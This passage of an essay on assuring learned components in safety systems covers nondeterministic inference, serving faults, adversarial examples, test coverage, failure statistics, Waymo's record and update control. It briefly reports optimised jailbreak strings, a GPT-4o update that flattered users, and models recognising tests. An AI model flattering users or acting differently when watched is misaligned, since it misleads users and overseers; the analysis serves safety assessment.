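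In the main experiment, the lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, and collected 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The answers first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

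Making a model's output repeatable slows it down. In a test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the new routines, which the lab had put little effort into optimising. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar gain in repeatability for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. Over 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in a single test, while the deterministic mode produced only one in each test.

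Whether a model outputs "Queens" or "New York City" doesn't affect anyone's safety, but a different token early in a long task can change the rest of the work. An assessor who tries to reproduce a dangerous answer may fail even though nobody has changed the model.

### Three serving faults at Anthropic

Rounding differences are at least small. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems made the answers of its Claude models noticeably worse while the models themselves stayed the same. Anthropic published a postmortem, which McAllister (2025), in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) both set out:

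| Fault | Effect | Main models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers configured for much longer texts | Worse answers; follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; fix on 4 September, fully rolled out by 18 September |
| Wrong settings on some servers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; errors in code | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August–2 September |
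| A compiler error in the step that selects the most probable tokens | The most probable token sometimes disappeared from the choice | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of those requests. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server.

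The compiler error was the hardest to find. To save time, the serving program used an approximate method to pick the most probable tokens, and this method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the problem, and engineers removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause. The error appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

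Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the problems users were reporting. Part of the company's explanation was that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (Willison, 2025). An evaluation that scores final answers will miss a fault if the model usually works around it.

The compiler error was in ordinary software, where the old assumptions still hold. Nobody can fully specify a good answer, but "the most probable token is always among the candidates" is a complete requirement that a program can check millions of times. Mike Hearn, a software developer quoted by InfoQ, noticed that the published test for this error printed the outputs without checking them, and that the company's remedies relied mainly on more evaluations. An assessor used to IEC 61508 would probably have asked first for a test that checks the requirement.

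### Equivalence classes and boundary values

Testers of conventional software rely on continuity to keep the number of tests manageable. For example, a boiler thermostat must cut off the burner when the water reaches 90 °C. Its sensor reports temperatures from 0 to 150 °C in steps of 0.1 °C, which gives 1,501 possible inputs. The specification divides these into two groups, below 90 °C and from 90 °C up, and the program should treat all the inputs in a group alike. Testers call these groups equivalence classes and test one input from each, such as 40 °C and 120 °C.

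Programmers tend to make mistakes where two classes meet, so the tester adds boundary values, here 89.9 °C and 90.0 °C. If the programmer typed "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to", the thermostat passes the tests at 40, 89.9 and 120 °C and fails only at 90.0 °C.

Four tests now stand in for 1,501, which is justified only if the program handles 41 °C the same way as 40 °C. A special case left in after debugging, for example, could make it handle them differently, but a reviewer can read the code and see that it contains a single comparison.

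A small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. The camera over the press also has two classes, "hand" and "no hand", but the boundary between them lies wherever training happened to put it, and a reviewer can't find it by reading the weights.

Salay and colleagues classed boundary-value analysis as directly usable for learned components because it doesn't require the tester to know how the component works inside. A tester can place a hand exactly at the edge of the zone the camera must monitor, but a network that passes this test may still fail with a different hand in the same place.

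Annex A of TR 5469 marks both techniques as applicable to AI in its tables on dynamic testing and black-box testing. But in a third table, on static analysis, it limits boundary-value analysis to software libraries and the code that describes the model, and warns that adequate coverage of the input space can be difficult to achieve.

The annex covers only Class I elements. The verdict "applicable" is correct for a trained formula that has two inputs and separates "safe" from "unsafe" with a straight line, but it doesn't extend to a network that detects hands.

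### Adversarial examples

A network can give different answers for two images that look identical to a person. Researchers call an image altered to cause such an error an adversarial example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published the best-known one in 2014. Their network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence, and after a change too faint to see, it classified the same photograph as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

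They explained this with simple arithmetic. Suppose a network just multiplies each of *n* pixel values by a weight and adds up the results, and a positive score means "hand". Somebody now changes every pixel by a small amount *ε*, each in the direction that lowers the score. If the weights have an average size of *m*, the score falls by

*ε* × *m* × *n*

If *ε* is one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale (1/255 of the full range), *m* is 0.01 and *n* is 150,528, the score falls by about 5.9, because all 150,528 tiny changes push it the same way. With the usual formula for turning scores into likelihoods, a fall from +3 to −2.9 lowers the likelihood of a hand from 95% to 5%.

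If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out. With weights of equal size, the typical shift is only *ε* × *m* × √*n*, or about 0.015, which makes no practical difference. A tester who adds random noise to images may therefore conclude that the network is very stable, because random tests almost never hit the neighbours on which it fails. Real networks are more complicated than a single sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like one for the same thing to happen.

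According to TR 5469, adversarial examples often work on networks with a different design from the one they were made for, and researchers have produced them in the physical world with stickers on objects. The report lists several defences, including training the network on such examples and trying to clean the image before it reaches the network. Later attacks got past two of the cleaning methods in some situations.

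Nobody is likely to attack a metal-stamping press with adversarial examples, and the committee accepts that protection can sometimes be unnecessary, for example if the only people an attacker could hurt are the attackers themselves. Accidental noise will very rarely line up the way an attacker's changes do. A manufacturer could therefore reasonably say that adversarial examples are a matter for security, not safety.

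They still undermine the argument from equivalence classes, and accidental changes can have similar effects. The committee warns that noise in the input may noticeably shift a model's output. In 2019, Azulay and Weiss showed that moving an object in an image by a few pixels or slightly resizing it can change the answers of standard image networks. A pass at 40 °C, together with a look at the code, shows that the thermostat works at every temperature below 90 °C, but a pass with one image of a hand is just some evidence about how often the network will pass with similar images.

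### MC/DC coverage

Testers also check whether their tests have exercised all of the code. The strictest measure in common use is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. DO-178C requires it for the most critical aircraft software, and IEC 61508 lists it as a technique with a target of 100%.

Suppose the boiler must cut off the burner if the water is too hot *or* the water level is low. This is one decision with two conditions. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself:

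| Test | Too hot? | Level low? | Burner cut off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes |

Only the temperature differs between tests 1 and 2, and only the water level between tests 1 and 3. Tests 1 and 2 alone make the program take both branches, so they would satisfy a weaker measure even if the programmer had forgotten the water level. With ten conditions, MC/DC typically needs 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

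The method works because each condition in the code corresponds to a condition in the specification. If tests derived from the requirements leave part of the code unexercised, either a test is missing or the code does something the requirements don't call for. TR 5469 likewise states that testers can work from the structure of the problem or of the software, and that testing conventional software is efficient because the two correspond to some degree. Most AI that learns from data lacks this correspondence, and TR 5469 concludes that many existing techniques are inefficient for it or don't work at all.

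The code that runs a simple neural network is short. It loops over the neurons, and for each one it multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds up the results, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. Processing one photograph of the empty press executes every line. Some sums will be positive and others negative, so the code also takes both branches. The decision has only one condition, so MC/DC reaches 100% as well.

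The result would be the same for an untrained network with random weights. The network applies a different formula for each combination of zero and nonzero neuron outputs. With 1,000 neurons, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰¹, although many can't occur. Running the network on the photograph tests only one combination.

### Neuron coverage

In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed replacing code coverage with neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds some threshold for at least one test image. They found that a handful of inputs could run all of a network's code but activate less than 34% of its neurons. They also built a tool that searched for images that activated more neurons and made several networks disagree. It found thousands of errors, including steering commands that would have sent a car into a guard rail.

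Other researchers soon proposed stricter versions. In 2018, Sun, Huang and colleagues adapted MC/DC, requiring tests to show how changing one neuron alone could affect a neuron in the next layer.

None of this showed that tests with higher coverage find more faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) by generating sets of test images designed to increase neuron coverage. The sets with higher coverage found fewer defects, looked less natural, and biased the networks towards particular answers. The errors DeepXplore found were real, but its search for disagreement between networks may have contributed more to finding them than coverage did.

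A likely reason is that a neuron isn't responsible for any one part of the task. If no test runs a line of code, the tests can't reveal a mistake in that line. But a network's mistakes come from many neurons acting together, and each of them may already have been active in hundreds of images that the network got right.

Code coverage isn't a reliable guide to the quality of tests either. In 2014, Inozemtseva and Holmes compared 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs and found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and the number of faults found, after controlling for the number of tests. Testers can still use low code coverage to find code that needs attention, but they can't tell from an inactive neuron what kind of image is missing.

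Research has since moved towards the test images themselves. In 2019 Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed measuring how much a network's internal response to an image differs from its responses to the training data, so that testers can pick surprising images. In 2023 Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared coverage measures with measures of how varied the test images are. The coverage measures predicted poorly how many faults a set of images would reveal, and one measure of variety did much better. They estimated the number of faults by grouping similar wrong answers and counting each group as one fault.

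### Proofs about neighbouring inputs

Unlike tests, a mathematical proof can cover every image close to a given one. A typical robustness proof shows that a network gives the same answer for all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than *ε*.

A simple way to attempt such a proof is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose an input *x* lies between 4 and 6, one neuron computes 2*x*, another computes *x*, and the output is the first minus twice the second. The true output is always 0. If a program tracks only ranges, the first neuron and twice the second both range from 8 to 12, so the calculated output ranges from −4 to 4. This range is correct but too wide to prove anything useful, and in a deep network the excess width grows with every layer.

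An exact method has to consider whether each neuron's sum is negative or positive, and the number of cases can double with every neuron. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues published an exact method called Reluplex and proved that the problem belongs to a class for which no fast general method is known. They used Reluplex to prove several properties of experimental 300-neuron networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, including some about the advisories the networks produce when the other aircraft is far away.

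These networks had only five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, so engineers could state the properties in terms that mattered for safety. They can't do this with the individual pixels that an image network takes as input. Newer tools can handle networks with millions of weights, but for image networks they usually prove only that very small changes to one particular image don't change the answer. Two photographs of the same hand taken a second apart can differ by far more than that.

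Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter found a way around the size limit in 2019. Their method adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. If one answer wins clearly enough, it is guaranteed to win for any nearby image too. The guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty, and they used 100,000 noisy copies per image. On a standard set of photographs, the method got 49% right with a guarantee against changes of a total size of 0.5. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 numbers in an image, each number changes by about a third of one brightness step.

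Annex A of TR 5469 describes formal proof as possible to some extent, but hardly possible for a whole AI application. The committee attributes this to the size of the executable code. That reason is wrong for a neural network, because its code is short and the difficulty comes from the number of neurons.

### Covering the conditions of use

The other reply is to measure how well the test images cover the conditions of use, as a data specification does for training images, instead of measuring coverage of the network. An assessor can understand the resulting evidence, and if a combination is missing, such as dark gloves in dim light, the tester knows what to photograph next.

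Testing each combination of conditions with a single image also assumes continuity. One image of a dark glove in dim light can represent all such images only if the network treats them alike, and adversarial examples show that it may not. The tester can use many images instead. If the network passes with 100 independently chosen images of dark gloves in dim light, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3% of such images. But the tester is then estimating an error rate, not checking one member of an equivalence class, and so faces the problems of statistical testing.

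### Verdicts on add-on standards and frontier model evaluations

Add-on standards restate repeatability, since TR 5469 explicitly limits learning to development wherever the AI could affect a safety function. TR 5469 treats continuity inconsistently. Its main text says developers have to examine continuity, and its pedestrian detector example includes the question of whether small changes to the input can alter the output. The annex carries the assumption over by calling equivalence classes and boundary values "applicable" without comment, although the note about Class I makes this less of a problem. TR 5469 restates correspondence most clearly, since it acknowledges that learned components lack it. For alternatives to tests based on code structure, it refers readers to a report on testing AI, ISO/IEC TR 29119-11.

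People who evaluate frontier models have largely given up on repeatability, and say so. They ask many questions, often several times each, and report averages. But until the faults of 2025, Anthropic's evaluations still relied on a related assumption, that users receive the same system the evaluators tested. The company has since committed to running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users, which partly replaces that assumption with testing.

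Evaluators carry over the assumption of continuity, that similar inputs produce similar behaviour, mostly when they treat a score on a fixed list of prompts as evidence about all similar prompts. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used optimisation to find strings of odd-looking text that made chatbots answer harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. They found the strings on open models, and many also worked on commercial ones such as ChatGPT. Developers now employ people to look for such inputs before release, so they know that a model's refusal of one wording is weak evidence that it will refuse another.

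An ordinary change to the wording of a model's instructions can also affect its performance. In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code that limited the text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for two models, and the company withdrew the instruction four days after introducing it. It now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes these instructions.

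Evaluators of frontier models don't present code coverage as evidence of how a model behaves, so the question of whether the two correspond rarely comes up. They haven't found another way to measure how much of a model's behaviour their tests have exercised. They rely instead on a list of test topics, whose completeness depends on the people who wrote it.

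## The assumption that evidence gathered before release holds in use

A manufacturer tests a safety system before delivery, and the system then runs for years in places the testers never visited. The test results support a claim about those years only if the tests covered the conditions of use, in roughly the proportions in which they occur, and if neither the product nor its surroundings change afterwards. A light curtain meets these requirements easily, because a hand breaks an infrared beam the same way in any season and the electronics stay the same until somebody replaces them. But the accuracy of a camera that detects hands with a neural network depends on the lighting, the gloves and the season, and the manufacturer will probably want to retrain the network before long.

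Under IEC 61508, a manufacturer can also claim credit for a good service record, an argument called "proven in use". For example, a company that wants to put an old controller program into a new machine can cite the hours the program has already run without a dangerous failure. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, list the conditions for such a count. The software must not change during the count, and the result applies only to that version on the same hardware. The operational profile, meaning the mix of inputs and how often each occurs, must be identical. Somebody must also record failures reliably, because an unnoticed failure counts as a success. IEC has revised the annex on proven in use for the third edition, with new wording, explanations and examples.

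### The zero-failure rule

Suppose dangerous failures come at a constant rate of *p* per hour. The chance of getting through *T* hours without one is then e^(−*pT*). A tester who wants 95% confidence looks for the *T* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

e^(−*pT*) = 0.05, so *pT* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *T* ≈ 3/*p*

If the true rate were *p* or worse, a clean record of this length would happen at most one time in 20. Showing a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour takes 30 million failure-free hours, which is about 3,400 years for one unit or 3.4 years for a fleet of 1,000.

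Part 7 of IEC 61508 applies this rule to existing software. In the table that Daniels and Tudor reproduce from it, a program needs 30 million failure-free hours to qualify for SIL 2 at 95% confidence, and 3 billion for SIL 4. A single failure raises the requirement from 3/*p* to about 4.7/*p*, provided no one changes the program. If engineers fix the fault, the count of hours restarts at zero, because the repaired program is a new one.

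Daniels and Tudor don't trust the rule for software at all. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fails on 29 February 2020. A fleet of 1,000 copies would by then have run for a total of 35 million hours, more than enough to support the claim of 10⁻⁷, and all 1,000 would fail together.

The example is a good one, but it shows a problem with the sample more than with the statistics, because four years without a 29 February do not fairly represent the conditions of use. This mistake is easier to make with a large fleet. Ten thousand cars running around the clock collect 30 million hours in about four months, and it may not snow in that time.

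### Two arguments from 1993

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing of this kind cannot show that a system meets the strictest targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft computer with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour flight, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

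In practice, testers find faults, fix them and carry on, so the program improves during the test. Reliability growth models extrapolate from this improvement. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft target after 23 repairs. But engineers can repair a fault only after it causes a failure, and the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to cause one.

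Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why removing faults brings diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early, so those that remain rarely cause failures, and removing each one improves the program very little. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

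They also worked out what a clean record should mean to an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of running for a further *t* hours without one is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If *t* equals *t*₀, the chance is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify 50% confidence that the next thousand will also be free of failure, and the same confidence about a billion hours requires observing a billion failure-free hours first.

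These arguments rule out less than people sometimes suppose. At the upper limit of SIL 1, 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, the zero-failure rule requires 300,000 hours of testing, which 100 machines can complete in about four months. Butler and Finelli also found an exception for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test one every tenth of a second, the 114 years of testing fall to 1.3, even with a single copy on test. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that they had never set a fixed numerical limit, although others often cited them for one. By then, faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, and the doubt was now whether the simulator and the program that judges the test results could be trusted.

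### Starting with some confidence

Few assessors start with no opinion. In a Bayesian analysis, the assessor states how confident they are before the test and then updates that confidence with the results. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a cautious version of this for self-driving cars. The assessor states only a confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no worse than some engineering target *ε*, which is stricter than the rate *p* that the test has to show. The method then assumes the least favourable situation that fits this statement. If the developers met their target, they only just met it. If they missed it, the true rate is just above *p*, where testing has the hardest job exposing it. After *T* hours without a failure, the confidence that the rate is below *p* is

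*θ*e^(−*εT*) / ( *θ*e^(−*εT*) + (1 − *θ*)e^(−*pT*) )

With a target ten times stricter than *p*, reaching 95% confidence takes this much testing:

| Confidence before the test | Failure-free hours needed | If *p* is 10⁻⁷ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3/*p* | 33 million |
| 80% | 1.7/*p* | 17 million |
| 90% | 0.8/*p* | 8 million |

An assessor who is already 90% confident needs almost three quarters less testing, but that still leaves eight million hours, and the assessor needs grounds for the initial confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting it from simulation and from verifying a simple conventional subsystem that can stop the car whatever the learned components do. The subsystem is the better source, since engineers have decades of experience with such subsystems. Confidence from simulation depends on how closely the simulated roads resemble real ones, so it relies on the same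 assumption at an earlier stage.

Another reply is that nobody needs to be confident about a product's whole life on the day it enters service. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes this argument for aircraft. The Airbus A320 family had flown over 62 million times, whereas flight tests before certification might amount to 1,000 flights. Those tests and assurance from the design process only have to justify the first six months with a few aircraft. If all goes well, the experience from those months justifies the next six with a larger fleet. Robotaxi companies expand similarly, one city after another. The argument works as long as each period resembles the one before and the product stays the same.

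### Data drift and concept drift

The surroundings of a learned component can change in two ways that matter. One is data drift, in which the inputs in use come to differ from those in training. The National Academies point out that training tends to achieve a low overall error rate by doing well on common cases and worse on rare ones, so errors increase when the rare cases become common. Suppose the camera over the press misses 1 bare hand in 10,000 and 1 dark glove in 100. When dark gloves make up 1% of the hands in its view, it misses about 2 hands in 10,000 overall. If the factory then changes its glove supplier and the share of dark gloves rises to 30%, the camera misses about 31 in 10,000, even though the camera itself has not changed.

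In concept drift, the right answer for a given input changes. TR 5469 gives the example of a model that judges from a distance sensor whether an operator is far enough from a machine. If somebody speeds up the machine without telling the model's developers, a distance that used to be safe no longer is. On the press, the safe distance is 40 centimetres as long as the die stops in a fifth of a second. If the brake wears and stopping takes three tenths of a second, the safe distance rises to 60 centimetres, and a network that learned to accept a hand at 50 centimetres is wrong to do so.

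A monitor can detect data drift by comparing new images with the training images, without needing the right answers. It would miss the worn brake, because the hands look the same as before. The committee obscures this by defining concept drift as accompanied by a change in the inputs and then giving an example in which the inputs stay the same.

Conventional change control doesn't reliably deal with either kind of change. A planned increase in machine speed should trigger an assessment under IEC 61508, but the procedure begins only when somebody proposes a change. Nobody proposes a change of season or a worn brake, so this part of the assumption stays hidden. Routine maintenance already deals with brake wear, but it doesn't cover changes in the colour of the gloves.

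The National Academies conclude that a system in an open world, where new kinds of objects keep appearing, needs continual retraining. A car, for example, will eventually meet a type of vehicle that didn't exist when its engineers collected the data. The old evidence slowly loses its relevance if the manufacturer leaves the network alone, but retraining produces a new network with no service record.

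### What TR 5469 asks anyone to do

In its passage on statistical evaluation, TR 5469 states openly that an error rate from testing holds only if the test data are "sufficiently similar to the production data". Stating the assumption this clearly is an improvement on the older documents.

TR 5469 is only a technical report, so nobody has to do anything about this. The passage is also thin as advice, because it gives no measure of similarity, sets no threshold for "sufficiently" and makes nobody responsible for checking. Advice elsewhere in the report fills some of the gap. It recommends that developers inspect a component for sources of data drift during the risk analysis and plan measures "where appropriate", and that systems "ideally" include some way of detecting drift. It also advises engineers to collect data on performance in use and to consider stepping in if an assumption behind the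 safety of the system no longer holds. Since the report only asks them to consider it, an assessor would have little basis for failing a manufacturer that did so and decided against stepping in.

The assumption is therefore restated, but little obliges anyone to act on it. A requirement to replace it would need numerical limits. For the press, it might oblige the manufacturer to record the brightness of every image and the colour of every glove, compare them each month with the test set, and switch back to the light curtain if more than 1% fall outside the tested range. Aviation has the same gap. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* lists drift monitoring among the new kinds of evidence regulators want, but describes the practical guidance for the operating phase as vague or left to developers and operators.

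### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In the company's own analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

For injury crashes, this is strong evidence. If human drivers would have had 1,000 such crashes over the same miles, Waymo's cars had 180, and chance moves a count of 180 by only about 13 in either direction. The comparison with human drivers is still open to dispute. Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that in Pennsylvania the rate of deaths per mile differs by a factor of about five between the safest and the most dangerous type of road. An 82% reduction is a factor of between five and six. A careless choice of human drivers to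 compare with could produce much of that gap, so the result depends heavily on how well Waymo matched the roads, cars and conditions.

The record is much weaker for deaths. Koopman and Widen put the American average at one death per 74 million miles, so average drivers would have caused three or four deaths in 270 million miles. Showing that a fleet does better than this average takes 222 million miles without a death, by the zero-failure rule, or about 350 million miles with one death. The record has grown quickly, since robotaxi companies were claiming only one to three million miles each when Koopman and Widen wrote. But it is only now becoming long enough to support any claim about deaths, and the average used for comparison includes drunk drivers and old cars.

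Some harms hardly show up in the record of past miles. Koopman and Widen give the example of a defective software update that causes a cluster of severe crashes before the company can withdraw it. A power cut that disables the traffic lights across a city could likewise disrupt hundreds of cars at once. Neither risk grows steadily with miles driven, so a long clean record is weak evidence that either is low.

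### Construction closures on the freeway

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). In San Francisco, a car had also tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department called the repeated entries into work zones an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. Its cars had been allowed on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

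According to Waymo, the incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they don't change the figure of 82%. The good record is compatible with the suspension because the record covers crashes over all miles, and the suspension concerns a situation that makes up very few of them. If one mile in 10,000 passes an active freeway work zone, 270 million miles include only 27,000 such miles. Even if no car had ever entered a closure, the zero-failure rule would only show that it happens less than once in 9,000 of those miles.

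The people at risk in a closure also differ from those who benefit most from fewer ordinary crashes. Koopman and Widen call this risk transfer and list road workers among the groups that might bear it. A total can fall by 82% while the risk to one group rises. It is unknown whether the risk to road workers has risen, and an average over the whole fleet could not show whether it has.

Checking whether the evidence still holds in use requires detailed records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, analyse a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. If the log only counts errors, an assessor can't tell needless braking from a failure to brake. Salako and Muhammad show that an assessor who compensates with cautious assumptions can still be dangerously optimistic. Even with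 a detailed log, when the monitor brakes and no accident follows, engineers have to work out what would have happened without the braking.

### What an update does to the count

The 270 million miles, treated so far as one driver's record, belong to many software versions, because robotaxi companies change their software as they go. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version tested, and that every new version needs some testing on the road. On this view, most of the miles no longer count. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks. Each version collects 24 million miles, in which average human drivers would cause about a third of a death. No version would stay in service long enough to show anything about deaths.

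An update usually fixes something, but Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that a repair can also introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault can be than the old one. To be confident that the program is even as good as it was before the last failure, someone has to run it for a long time without a failure from the repair. A repair can also fail to work. The DMV had already restricted Waymo after similar incidents on 18 May 2026, and the company had taken corrective steps, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

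Waymo's defenders could reply that the accident rate may hardly change between versions if a conventional safety subsystem prevents most accidents and stays the same. Zhao and colleagues accept pooling the miles from different versions as a first approximation in such a case. They also cite a study that found roughly constant accident rates for self-driving cars over time, though they don't think this is enough to justify assuming a constant rate.

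An assessor can give partial credit for miles driven before conditions changed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculated how much credit to give when an unchanged car moves from winter to summer driving. In their example, if the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count for about as much as 120 summer ones. With 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor's confidence rises from 84% with no winter record to 90% with 1,000 winter scenarios. It then levels off, because the assessor still doubts whether the seasons are comparable.

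They leave changes to the software for future work. Zhao and colleagues had already extended their mathematics to new versions, but an assessor who uses it still has to supply a belief about how the new version compares with the old, which is difficult for a retrained network. Suppose the old network was wrong on 100 of 100,000 test images and the new one is wrong on 50. The new network is better on average, but if the old one got 30 of those 50 images right, experience with it could not have revealed those 30 errors.

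The old miles do support a different claim, about the company. If each of its last *n* updates was good, and an observer started with no opinion about how reliable its updates are, Littlewood and Strigini give the chance that the next one will be good as

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After 20 good updates, the estimated chance that the next one is bad is still about 1 in 22. That is a poor record for a safety function, though it would be respectable for a software company, so each update still needs its own evidence.

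### Approving changes in advance

TR 5469 rules out learning after installation wherever the AI could affect a safety function, because a network that keeps learning moves steadily away from the behaviour that testers examined. But the rule doesn't limit how often a manufacturer may install a new network. A company that retrains and reinstalls its network every week complies, although over a year its product may change as much as one that learns continuously.

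The committee recommends planning the update procedure from the earliest stages of design, because the machine has to detect when it is safe to install an update and whether the installation has failed. It also recommends repeating the validation after each round of training, but it doesn't specify what a new version has to achieve before it may replace the old one.

In December 2022, the US Congress authorised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their risks and benefits. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Any change outside the plan goes through the normal process.

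For example, the plan for a program that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays might allow retraining on images from new models of scanner. For each scanner, the new version would have to find at least as many collapsed lungs as the old one in a fixed set of test images, with no more false alarms. Extending the program to detect broken ribs as well would need a new application. Under such a plan, the manufacturer reuses the hazard analysis, the test images and the pass mark, but must test each new version rather than assume that the old evidence still applies. The plan also sets the pass mark before anyone has a commercial reason to lower it.

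Reusing the same test images weakens the manufacturer's plan. Suppose an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the engineers try 20 inadequate versions and release whichever passes, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Using fresh test images for each attempt doesn't remove the problem, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck, so the plan also needs a limit on attempts or a stricter pass mark. Test images also go out of date. A fixed set from 2024 can show only that the 2027 version still works on the patients of 2024, who may differ from those of 2027.

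### Hosted frontier models

A company that hosts a frontier model can change it for every user at once. Some companies offer dated versions that customers can keep for a while, but many people use whatever version is current. Answers can also get worse while the model's weights stay the same, as happened with Anthropic's serving faults in 2025 and its word limit in April 2026.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI said the update had done well in its standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of real users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided the release measured flattery. Even the trial with real users didn't reveal the problem,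 because nobody was recording it. Daniels and Tudor's requirement for reliable records of failures therefore applies to a chatbot as well as to a press.

The number of trials that the zero-failure rule requires is easier to reach for language models than for cars. To show that fewer than one request in a million gets a dangerous answer, a developer needs about 3 million requests with no dangerous answers. A computer can run those in days, although a person or program must also judge every answer correctly. Choosing requests that represent actual use is much harder. People find new uses for a model after its release, and once somebody publishes a wording that gets past its refusals, that wording goes from almost never being used to being used thousands of times a day. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests may not be typical.

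Developers have partly replaced the assumption by releasing updates to a few users first and monitoring the model's answers afterwards. They still rely on it when they update a model and treat the earlier version's safety results as if they described the new one. A system card records how one version behaved in tests in the weeks before its release. Customers who have built a product on the model would find it useful to know which of those tests the developer has repeated since, but a system card written at release can't include that information.

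## The assumption that parts can be separated and duplicates fail independently

Engineers keep safety work manageable by dividing the system, giving each hazard its own protective measure and checking that measure separately. Where one device cannot be dependable enough, they install two and count on the second to work when the first fails. Learned components are much harder to divide in these ways than a fence and a light curtain on a press. Moving the fence does not make the curtain less effective, and a broken receiver in the curtain does not affect the fence.

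### Changing one thing at a time

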